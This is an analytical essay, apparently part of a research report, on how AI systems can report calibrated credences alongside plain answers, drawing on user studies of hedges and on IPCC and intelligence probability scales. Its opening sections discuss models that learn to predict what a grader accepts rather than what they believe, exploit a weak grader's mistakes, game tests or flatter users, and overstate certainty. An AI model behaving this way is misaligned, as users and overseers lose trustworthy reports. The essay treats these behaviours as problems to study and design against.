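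### Why feedback alone can't guarantee honesty

To reward a report for honesty, somebody has to judge it, and the judge may know less than the model. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to train an AI to report what it believes even about facts its developers can't observe. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that feedback on the model's behaviour can't guarantee honest reports of this kind, even if the feedback is always correct during training.

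Suppose developers train a model to give the opening years of bridges, and they reward answers that match an archive. The archive is correct for every bridge in the training set. Training could produce a model that gives its own best guess or one that predicts the year in the archive. If both are accurate enough, they give the same answers and earn the same reward, so training does not favour the first over the second. Later, a user asks about a bridge for which the archive has the wrong year. The first model answers 1907, the year it considers most probable, and the second answers 1911, the year in the archive.

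Friedl and colleagues call the second model an evaluation simulator. They prove that a training method may produce the simulator if it doesn't distinguish between models that do equally well in training and the evaluator makes mistakes in some situation outside training. A companion theorem covers evaluators that make mistakes during training. If a model can learn the pattern of those mistakes, predicting the archive earns more reward than honesty, so every model that earns the highest possible reward is a simulator.

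The proofs assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that the model is right about what it observes directly, and that it performs as well as possible. Each answer gives the value of one variable, and an honest answer is the value the model considers most probable. The main theorem shows only that dishonesty is possible, not how likely it is. Real training starts from a model with existing tendencies, and it may well produce an honest model if that is easier to reach from there than a dishonest one. Developers could also use evidence from the model's activations in addition to feedback on its behaviour.

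OpenAI's weak grader made mistakes that the model learned to exploit, but the model's confessions still became honest. This is consistent with the companion theorem, which assumes that an answer is a bare value without evidence, whereas a confession can include evidence. If a confession points to a sentence with the wrong number of words, even a weak grader can check it and reach the correct verdict. The theorem's warning applies more strongly to faults that the grader couldn't confirm even after reading an honest account of them.

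### From misconduct to credences

A model's report of its credence is harder to check than most confessions. The model can count the words in its letter again and show the grader where it failed, but nothing in a conversation about a bridge proves that 0.60 was its real degree of belief. A grader who doesn't know the opening date can only judge whether the number seems reasonable. The easiest way for the model to earn that grader's reward is to predict what the grader will find reasonable, which is the simulator's strategy.

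Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty doesn't cover this case, because "1907" is the honest answer whether the model's credence is 0.60 or 0.99. But the same ambiguity arises with probabilities. A model could report the chance that its answer is true or the chance that the evaluator will accept it, and training rewards both equally as long as the evaluator is always right.

When the outcome is known, a developer can score the report with a rule such as the Brier score and doesn't need a judge of honesty. Damani and colleagues had to reward correctness as well as calibration, so that the model wouldn't pick absurd answers that were easy to rate. OpenAI's separation of rewards would remove that incentive, because the penalty would apply only to the report. The developer could also use the logarithmic score, which Damani and colleagues' combined reward rules out. This argument rests on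 how the rewards work, since none of these confession experiments trained such a report.

A simpler report that offers only an answer or "I don't know" needs more careful tuning. Bottman and Oblomkov tested a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when

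λ < p / (1 − p)

The model initially got 70.1 percent of its attempted mathematics problems right, which puts the threshold at about 2.3. It kept answering when the penalty was about 3, just above the threshold, but with a penalty of about 9 it learned to say "I don't know" to almost everything, including problems it could have solved. A developer who wanted a more candid model could easily set the penalty too high and train it to understate what it knows.

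Confessions are less reliable when a model is confused, so the training may also transfer poorly to factual doubt. Dietz and colleagues' reporter generalized well to most kinds of misconduct it hadn't been trained on, but did very badly at detecting made-up statistics unless its training included them. They suggest that a model detects when it is flattering a user or gaming a test, but may not detect that a figure it has invented is false. An invented opening date is much more like an invented statistic than like cheating, so a developer who wants credence reports on such dates will probably have to train them on factual questions with known answers, even if the model already confesses reliably to misconduct.

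## User studies of hedges and confidence labels

An accurate credence report helps users only if it leads them to accept more right answers or fewer wrong ones. Researchers distinguish reliance, which is whether a person accepts, checks or rejects an AI's answer, from trust, which is the attitude people report when asked. Many user studies measure only trust, and a change in trust can be good or bad.

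Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user accepts 90 percent of both the right and the wrong ones, or 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. A warning that lowers acceptance to 70 percent for all answers prevents 4 errors but makes the user reject 16 more right answers. If the warning lowers acceptance only for wrong answers, it prevents the same 4 errors without making the user reject any more right answers. In both cases, the user might tell a researcher that they trust the assistant less.

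### First-person hedges

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment that measured behaviour as well as trust. The researchers gave 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. For two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

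| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference compared with the unhedged AI. The AI was right half the time on yes-or-no questions, so people couldn't have raised their accuracy just by disagreeing with it more often. They must have become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. An exploratory analysis attributed the gain to people accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Since the hedges contained no information about correctness, the improvement probably came from people's own checking. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34 percent of the hedged answers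 and 23 percent of the unhedged ones.

The hedges improved accuracy even on questions where the AI's answer had none. People in the group that saw hedges were right on 75.7 percent of questions with a hedged answer and 73.6 percent of the others, not a significant difference. They may have become warier of the AI in general. They were also less keen to use it again (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 without hedges), although their beliefs about its competence and honesty hardly changed.

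This is only indirect evidence about a well-calibrated assistant, whose hedges would fall mostly on its wrong answers. Caution also helps users more than usual when an AI is wrong half the time, and people without AI did at least as well as those with it. An assistant that was right 95 times in 100 would leave far fewer errors for cautious users to catch.

The exact phrase also affects how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), they did so 4 percent of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68 percent after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92 percent after "I'm quite sure it's". All the figures are multiples of 4 percent, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

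*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) cites earlier work in which people relied on a plain answer even more than on one that stressed its certainty. So users who see only "It opened in 1907" will probably treat it like "I'm certain it opened in 1907".

Rathi and colleagues tested whether people react to hedges the same way in different languages. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and showed each person 60 hard geography questions, half in English. People saw only the opening of an AI's reply to each question, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. When the opening expressed strong certainty, they relied on the AI 66 percent of the time in English, 55 percent in French, 62 percent in German and 79 percent in Japanese.

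The same people also relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese than in English. Hedges are more common in ordinary Japanese, so readers may see them as weaker signs of doubt. GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese, but this didn't protect readers because they discounted the hedges.

Rathi and colleagues estimate the risk to users by multiplying how often people rely on strongly worded answers by how often such answers are wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives 0.66 × 0.11, or about 7 percent, in English and about 12 percent in Japanese. The calculation combines reliance on trivia answers with error rates on exam questions and assumes people rely equally on right and wrong answers. The researchers couldn't test that assumption because participants never saw the answers. They also didn't include percentages, which might keep their meaning across languages better than hedges do.

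### What readers infer from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well readers can judge a model's confidence from what it writes. In experiments with 301 people and three older models, participants read a question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's token-probability or P(True) confidence, which participants never saw.

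The models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied both the wording and the length of the explanations. Readers gave the highest estimates after "I am sure", lower ones after "I am somewhat sure", and the lowest after "I am not sure". They also gave higher estimates to longer explanations. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest had about nine words, giving only the answer and a phrase of confidence. The extra text didn't help readers spot errors, since the AUROC was 0.54 for the long versions and 0.57 for the shortest. An assistant can therefore seem more reliable just by giving longer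 explanations.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an assistant with calibrated wording by keeping only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated than in the first experiment and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This supports the single candid voice, because three simple phrases were enough to pass on useful information.

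But people's own answers did not improve. They picked the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of those same questions. They could recognize a doubtful answer but had no better one to replace it with. Kim's participants could search the web, which may be why their accuracy rose. A credence of 0.60 for the bridge date is likewise most useful to someone who can consult an archive.

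The simulation can't show how people would behave after weeks with an assistant whose wording reliably matched its confidence. Each participant saw wording unrelated to the model's confidence, so nobody had a chance to learn to rely on the phrases.

### Labels, percentages and sources

The largest study to compare formats is *When Should I Trust This?*, by Greta Warren, Augenstein and four co-authors. They began by interviewing eight American chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, and showing them designs for confidence indicators. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, and most preferred a percentage to a label such as "high confidence". But they disagreed about what the percentage meant, and several changed their interpretation during the interview. The table shows what "60%" would mean under each interpretation if it appeared below the answer "The bridge crosses a canal and opened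 in 1907".

| Reading | What the user would conclude |
|---|---|
| Chance of being right | Of many answers like this, about 60 in 100 are right |
| Share that is right | Some of the answer is wrong, perhaps the date |
| Match to a source | About 60 percent of the answer comes from the page it cites |
| Proof of checking | The AI has already checked the answer |

The last reading is the most dangerous. One interviewee took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Attaching the number to a single claim, such as "opened in 1907: 60% likely", would rule out the second reading but not the last, so a developer would also have to explain where the number comes from. The interviewees asked for such explanations, and often for sources they could inspect.

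The second part was a survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Most thought it important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health (79 percent), legal matters (77 percent) or finance (72 percent), compared with 59 percent for everyday questions. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence level was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources. The survey relied on self-reports, so the share who said they check answers at least some of the time (almost 95 percent) may be too high.

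For the experiment, 5,151 people each saw one screenshot of a chatbot conversation. It was about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. One group saw no indicator. The others saw one of these:

- a label beneath the answer for high or low confidence
- a percentage in the same place, either 85 or 30
- the high or low label in a more prominent chat bubble
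- icons for sources
- source icons together with confident or doubtful wording in the answer

Participants rated the chatbot on five-point scales, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated it again. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The figure for high versus low confidence is calculated from the averages and spreads in the paper.

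| Comparison | Rating | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer over wrong answer | Accuracy, before the reveal | 0.16 |
| High confidence over low confidence | Accuracy, before the reveal | about 0.17 |
| Label over percentage | Trust, before the reveal | 0.13 |
| Source icons over percentage | Trust, before the reveal | 0.16 |
| Sources with wording over bubble | Enough information to judge, before the reveal | 0.14 |
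| Right answer over wrong answer | Trust, after the reveal | 1.94 |

The type of indicator mattered very little, explaining at most 0.4 percent of the variation in any rating that other factors left unexplained. Participants trusted percentages least before the reveal, although the interviewees had preferred them. The lower trust may have been appropriate, since many of the answers were wrong.

Presenting answers with high rather than low confidence raised their average accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77. This effect didn't differ detectably between right and wrong answers. The researchers had assigned the confidence levels without regard to correctness, so a low level made people doubt right answers too. An indicator like this can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if right answers tend to get higher confidence levels, and even then the effect would be small.

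Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust or their overall impression of the chatbot. This suggests that developers can't expect a confidence label to protect a chatbot's reputation after an error. The indicators may still have been useful beforehand, since people only need an estimate until they know whether the answer is right.

Average trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence indicator and by 0.41 after a low one. The larger drop may only reflect higher starting trust, if the high-confidence indicator had raised it. Augenstein and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable because users lose so much trust after a confident error. Developers can't apply that advice to a credence report, because a number lowered from 0.60 to 0.45 to avoid disappointing people is no longer the model's credence.

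Participants judged a single screenshot and had no decision to make. The experiment therefore can't show whether they would have checked the drug dose before taking it or how they would treat the percentages after seeing a hundred of them.

### Marking or removing the doubtful parts

An answer usually contains several claims, so a single percentage may be too coarse. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three levels of detail. They gave 192 people the same eight medical questions with the same answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong. One group saw a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a second saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step, a third saw uncertain words shaded red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

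| Uncertainty shown for | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference | Final answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points | 64.8% |

None of the formats made people more accurate. Red words made people agree with the AI more often, whether its answer was right or wrong. People shown the whole-answer score had the smallest gap between how often they accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, but that may be chance. Each group made only about 190 judgements of wrong answers, so random variation could easily shift a group's acceptance rate for wrong answers by several percentage points.

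People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps clicked on links for 32 percent of the questions and searched the web for 25 percent, compared with 56 and 34 percent in the group that saw no uncertainty. They also became less confident in their final answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge reliability without leaving the page. But their accuracy didn't rise, so it is equally possible that they wrongly assumed a detailed display meant the answer had been checked, like the interviewee who thought that high confidence meant "verified".

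People who saw the whole-answer score reported searching the internet more often when the AI was wrong (51 percent) than when it was right (40 percent). Among people who saw no uncertainty information, there was no significant difference. The score may have helped people who saw it choose what to check, but not enough to improve their answers.

The researchers didn't select answers with good uncertainty scores, because they wanted to reflect current methods, which are often overconfident. The study therefore fairly tests the numbers a developer could easily have shown at the time, but it can't rule out that a well-calibrated number would help.

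Highlighting can also make people too cautious. Augenstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), in which marking the uncertain parts of an answer made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more right ones. Whether highlighting is worthwhile therefore depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

A developer could instead remove the doubtful parts. Do and Geyer studied showing or hiding low-factuality content with 148 people in *Hide or Highlight* (2025), and Augenstein and colleagues cite it as evidence that removing false information can increase trust. The extra trust may be deserved if the remaining text is more accurate. But a trust rating can't show whether people judge that text any better, and readers no longer see that the model doubted something it left out. In the bridge example, deleting the doubtful date would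 also leave the question unanswered.

### Scrutiny in real conversations

Participants in an experiment know they are being studied and may check answers more than usual. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked at 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. They used a language model to classify the user's next message as accepting the answer, checking it ("Are you sure?") or challenging it with an objection or correction. Users checked or challenged 28.7 percent of the answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation and received a relevant reply.

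Hedges made little difference to whether users checked, challenged or accepted an answer. After adjusting for topic, answer length, model and stage of the conversation, the ratio of checks to acceptances was 10 percent higher after answers with uncertain wording than after other answers, and the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 4 percent higher. In conversations about technical help, users checked answers with uncertain wording slightly more often but challenged them less often. Features of the answer predicted what the user did next barely better than chance.

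Users may also have had few sources to check the answers against. About 32 percent of the answers mentioned research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3 percent contained a web address. Exporting the conversations may have removed some links.

These records can't show whether hedges helped people, because the researchers didn't know which answers were right. Models may also hedge more on difficult questions, where users would have doubted the answers anyway. Someone who found the correct answer in another tab and carried on chatting would usually count as accepting the model's answer, and someone who left without replying wouldn't be counted at all. Biswas and Lin therefore measured only the doubt that users expressed in the chat, which is one part of reliance.

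The conversational voice can also make people less careful without sounding any more certain. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an assistant recommended things like an apartment or a restaurant to 180 people. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. These people felt better understood, spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including some that broke a requirement in the task. Their general trust in the assistant was no different, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the problem.

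In a small pilot for that study, 21 people each saw one recommendation that contradicted its own supporting source, and only one person noticed. Users are unlikely to spot a factual error such as a wrong opening date unaided, so a warning beside the date would be useful.

### A confident answer beside a low number

A direct test of a two-register design would show people a plainly worded answer next to a low credence and record what they did with the answer. A limited search found no experiment that isolates this case, but three come close.

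In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people shopped with an AI search tool that gave everyone the same answers. Some participants saw the less reliable measurements highlighted in red, with the surrounding sentences left plain. In the third task, the first answer often contained mistakes marked this way, and the researchers wanted to see whether people would search again. Kim and colleagues count the results as evidence that expressing uncertainty is promising, particularly when the estimates are well calibrated. The red highlighting is a kind of second register, but it has only one or two levels and gives no probability.

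Some participants in Augenstein and colleagues' experiment saw "30%" beneath an answer with no hedge. This is the closest match to an AI with separate registers, but the published comparison of high and low confidence combines all four confidence formats, including the one that put the doubt into the wording. The format made no detectable difference to how confidence affected perceived accuracy, so there is no sign that people ignored numbers more than hedges. However, participants did not have to act on the answers.

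Villavicencio and colleagues recorded people's actions and showed a score beside unchanged text. But they compared whole groups and didn't separately report what people did when the score indicated serious doubt.

A better experiment would have four groups, who see either plain or hedged wording, with or without a number. A fifth group would see "It definitely opened in 1907" beside a low credence. The numbers should be well calibrated, and each person should see enough answers, with occasional feedback, to learn whether the numbers are worth using. Most of the answers should be right, as they are in ordinary use, so that excessive caution has realistic consequences.

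The main result should be the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, measured separately. Let q be the share of answers that are right, R and W the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept, g the gain from accepting a right answer and l the loss from accepting a wrong one. If rejecting an answer gains and loses nothing, the average value to the user is

V = q × R × g − (1 − q) × W × l

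In the example with 100 answers, suppose a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts 4. Without a warning, the user gains 72 points and loses 72. With the indiscriminate warning, the user gains 56 and loses 56, which is no better. With the warning that affects only wrong answers, the user gains 72 and loses 56, a net gain of 16. Researchers would also need to deduct points for any time spent checking.

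They could then ask people what the number meant, and have them email the answer to a colleague to see whether they mention the doubt. They could tell half the participants that the date is for a photo caption and half that it is for a legal dispute, to test whether people check more when the stakes are higher. The group that sees "definitely" beside a low credence would show whether people follow the word or the number when the two conflict. If they follow the word, displaying the AI's actual credence won't protect them, and the developer will have to correct the prose.

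## Human precedents for giving words and numbers together

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts also have to tell non-specialists how likely something is, and both groups give their probability phrases fixed numerical meanings. Psychologists have tested how people read these phrases when the numbers appear beside them, in a separate table, or not at all.

### The climate panel's two scales

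The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, gave IPCC authors two scales. The likelihood scale expresses the probability of an outcome in seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The confidence scale, from "very low" to "very high", rates the basis for a finding by the quality and amount of the evidence, how consistent the evidence is, and how far experts agree.

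The guidance warns readers not to treat confidence as a probability. For example, a person can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. The guidance also bars authors from writing "about as likely as not" when they don't know.

Authors normally state a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and they can then leave out the confidence level. When they know less, they give a confidence level alone or only describe the evidence, as in "limited evidence, medium agreement". Readers can therefore take a missing probability as a sign that the authors knew less, but they get no such sign from a probe, which gives a number for any claim.

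Even expert authors find the system hard to apply. *Confident, likely, or both* notes criticism that authors used the system inconsistently in the panel's fifth assessment and that the differences between its scales are still unclear.

### The intelligence directive

US intelligence agencies follow a similar list in Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies.)

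| IPCC phrase | Range | ICD 203 phrase | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

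A credence of 0.60 for the bridge date would be "about as likely as not" in a climate report and "likely" in an intelligence report. The climate panel's ranges also overlap, so a 95 percent probability is both "likely" and "very likely". A developer who told an assistant to use "likely" correctly would have to specify which definition to use.

ICD 203 also distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgement, and bars analysts from stating both in one sentence. A hurried reader of "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" could think an attack is almost impossible, when the analyst meant a 30 percent chance supported by good sources. The analyst should instead write "An attack is unlikely" and then, in a separate sentence, "We have high confidence in this judgement because several independent sources agree."

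According to the National Intelligence University, questions from senior readers showed that they had trouble with sentences that combined a confidence level with a likelihood phrase. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed IPCC authors, and their results suggest that adding a confidence level may change how even experts read a likelihood phrase.

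Some AI systems make this mistake when they label an answer "Confidence: 60%", which combines the name of the confidence scale with the unit of the likelihood scale. "60% likely" would be clearer.

### How people read the panel's phrases

In 2014, Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson published a test of the panel's phrases, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 24 countries in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports that contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability and the lowest and highest values they thought the sentence could mean.

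Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes the two randomly assigned formats. One group read the sentences as the panel prints them and also received its table of phrases and ranges. The other group always saw the range inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Both groups had the numbers, so the experiment compared where the numbers appeared, not words alone with words and numbers.

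| Phrase | Estimates within the panel's range, numbers in a table | Estimates within the panel's range, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

In every sample, people took the phrases to mean something closer to 50 percent than the authors intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that the vast majority read "very likely" as around 70 percent. Moving the numerical range into the sentence roughly doubled agreement for the two extreme phrases. It also helped people tell the phrases apart and interpret them more similarly across languages, which could matter for an assistant that hedges in both Japanese and English.

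Still, more than half of the estimates fell outside the range printed in the sentence. Some people may have given their own opinion of the climate claim instead of what the authors meant. In an earlier American survey, people's interpretations varied with their ideology.

Part of the problem is that the panel's ranges don't match ordinary usage. Budescu and other colleagues worked out new ranges from what American participants said the four phrases meant in daily life, then applied them to the Australian and British responses. About 40 percent of those estimates fell within the new ranges, and 26 percent within the panel's. Budescu recommends using such ranges and always printing the numbers next to the phrase. Authors who know more could narrow the range, for example to "likely (65%–75%)".

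N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft one of the panel's 2014 summaries, saw no need for change. He told Verma, Howgego and Padma that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing descriptions and that none had "raised any serious objection". But people who read "very likely" as 70 percent don't know they have misread it, so they have no reason to object. A developer who relies on complaints to learn whether users understand an assistant's hedges would miss the same problem.

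### Words, numbers or both

The probability phrases used by intelligence agencies have the same weakness. In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) re-analysed an experiment by Wintle and colleagues on the US standard. The original scoring had penalized precise answers. If a phrase officially meant 40 to 60 percent and a reader answered 45 to 55, the reader scored only half, even though the whole answer was within the range. Correcting this raised agreement but left the differences between formats much the same. The corrected results also supported the original conclusion that the agencies' methods don't get analysts and readers to attach the same meaning to a phrase.

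The same two researchers also tested whether the phrase is needed, in an experiment with 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. Participants first saw NATO's list, in which "likely" means 60 to 90 percent and "unlikely" means 10 to 40 percent. They then read a phrase, a range or both in a forecast about the survival of 1,000 displaced civilians, and estimated the probability the analyst had in mind.

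Among people who had seen the full list, 40 percent of those who read only the phrase gave an estimate in the right range, compared with 69 percent both of those who read the phrase with the range and of those who read the range alone. People who read only the phrase barely distinguished "likely" from "unlikely", and their median estimate for each was close to 50 percent. Almost a quarter of them answered exactly 50, perhaps to say that they didn't know.

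The test favours numbers, because someone who reads "60% to 90%" can get a perfect score by repeating it. It doesn't show that numbers lead to better decisions. A reader could also easily mistake the range in "likely (60%–90%)", which defines the word, for the analyst's uncertainty about this particular forecast. A single credence such as 0.60 avoids that confusion.

Although numbers communicate well, institutions keep the phrases partly because people tend to prefer giving words and receiving numbers, as Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues found in 1993. Budescu explains that speakers find words more natural. They also worry that an exact figure implies more precision than they have.

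Speakers may also choose words over numbers to persuade. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) found that people did this strategically in experiments where ordinary participants described the chances of abstract events and academics described research results to policymakers. Someone who wants a listener to accept the 1907 date can say "probably" at a credence of 0.60 and let the listener imagine 0.80, without saying anything false. Training can have a similar effect on an assistant that doesn't intend to persuade. If users reward answers that sound surer, the assistant can learn to exaggerate, and vague words leave more room for this than a number that developers later score.

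Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities communicate an implied recommendation more clearly than the probability itself, and that numbers do the opposite. For example, "It's doubtful that the bridge opened in 1907" suggests leaving the date out of a caption, whereas "40 percent likely" leaves that decision to the reader. This is a reason to keep the phrase when a user wants advice, even if it doesn't help them understand the probability.

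### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Many communicators fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this with 4,249 people. Participants read short texts on topics such as British unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

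The table combines the four experiments and compares each addition with the plain figure. The effects are in standard deviations.

| Added to the figure | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the figure | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Sentence about uncertainty | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The range slightly reduced trust in the figure and had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vague sentence reduced both kinds of trust more. On migration, people's existing attitudes affected how much they trusted the figure but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

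The researchers then ran a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made readers see the figure as less certain, without measurably reducing their trust in it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same result for a COVID-19 statistic among 10,519 people in 12 countries.

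These studies don't show that numbers are always safer than words, because the sentence they compared with a range didn't indicate how large the uncertainty was. The comparison applies best to an assistant choosing between "I'm not sure, but" and "60 percent likely". A range around an unemployment rate also implies only a small error, while a credence of 0.60 means a 40 percent chance that the answer is wrong. Chatbot users may react differently too, since participants in Augenstein and colleagues' experiment trusted percentages less than labels.

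People also responded more to the presence of uncertainty than to its size. In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range and found no significant difference in how uncertain the figure seemed. Readers who see a single credence may likewise notice that the assistant has doubts but not judge how serious they are, at least until they have other numbers to compare it with.

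### What carries over to an AI

The position of the number should matter for an assistant too. If the number is in a sidebar, users have to connect it with the sentence themselves, as readers of the panel's table do. Writing "It probably opened in 1907 (60% likely)" saves them that step.

The rule in ICD 203 also applies to an AI, though an AI may be unable to use both scales well. In Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 chose good phrases for likelihood but poor ones for the certainty of the estimate. For now, a second sentence that names the evidence, such as "I found only one local newspaper report", would probably be more useful than a confidence level, because the user can check the evidence.

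A chatbot can't easily claim the authority of an institution like the IPCC or ODNI. IPCC authors have to explain in the text how they judged the evidence and agreement, and review editors check that they use the phrases consistently. ODNI regularly reviews analysts' work and has an official who hears complaints about bias. Readers of either kind of report can hold somebody responsible for the number. A chatbot produces its number in moments, and no person has examined the claim. Participants in the trust studies were mostly judging official or scientific statistics, so their tolerance of stated uncertainty may not extend to a chatbot.

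The number of claims also differs. Climate authors use the calibrated phrases for key findings and can state a finding as plain fact when the evidence is overwhelming. A chat answer may contain dozens of claims, so an assistant could show numbers only for doubtful claims that affect what the user will do, and put the other numbers in a log or a panel that opens on request.

In both institutions the number defines the phrase, so the two can't conflict. Developers can get the same consistency from an AI by obtaining the number first and choosing a phrase to fit it, as Yeh and colleagues' rewriting system does.

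The number shown in a conversation can therefore be produced outside it. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that authors each write down their own assessment before a group discussion, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. A developer can similarly obtain the credence without showing the assistant the user's opinions or its own confident prose, and then print it beside the claim. The developer should also log the original number and produce any new estimate outside the chat, so that the user's objections can't influence it.

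## Ways to check that the two registers agree

A developer who logs the assistant's credence outside the chat can later compare it with what the assistant told the user. The developer needs a rule for what counts as a disagreement, because a good answer often leaves out doubts that appear in the log.

### What counts as a disagreement

A workable rule is that an AI may leave a doubt out of conversation but may not imply a probability that contradicts its reported credence. An AI that reports a credence of 0.60 would break this rule by saying "It definitely opened in 1907", and one that reports 0.99 would break it by saying "It might have opened in 1907", because that implies more doubt than it reported.

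The plain sentence "It opened in 1907" is a harder case. The test can reasonably treat it as implying only that the credence is high enough for the user's purpose. Most readers take a plain sentence as near certainty, but if the test required that, the assistant could never leave out a doubt. If the test took a plain sentence to imply nothing, the assistant could pass by dropping all its hedges. The points scheme described earlier sets the threshold at 0.5 for a photo caption and 0.8 for a legal dispute, so a plain "1907" with a credence of 0.60 passes in the caption and fails in the dispute. The threshold shouldn't go below 0.5, because an assistant that asserts something it considers more likely false than true has done more than leave out a doubt.

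The assistant often doesn't know what the user plans to do, so the developer should set these thresholds for each kind of question before seeing any results. Otherwise the developer could easily pick thresholds that hide most of the disagreements.

The rule also misses some misleading answers. Suppose the assistant writes "The plaque on the bridge gives 1907" and doesn't mention that it thinks the plaque is wrong. The sentence is true and the report gives it 0.99, so the registers agree, but the user will believe the wrong date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 treats "important omissions" as a separate measure in its behavioural audit, and a developer who uses this rule would need a similar measure.

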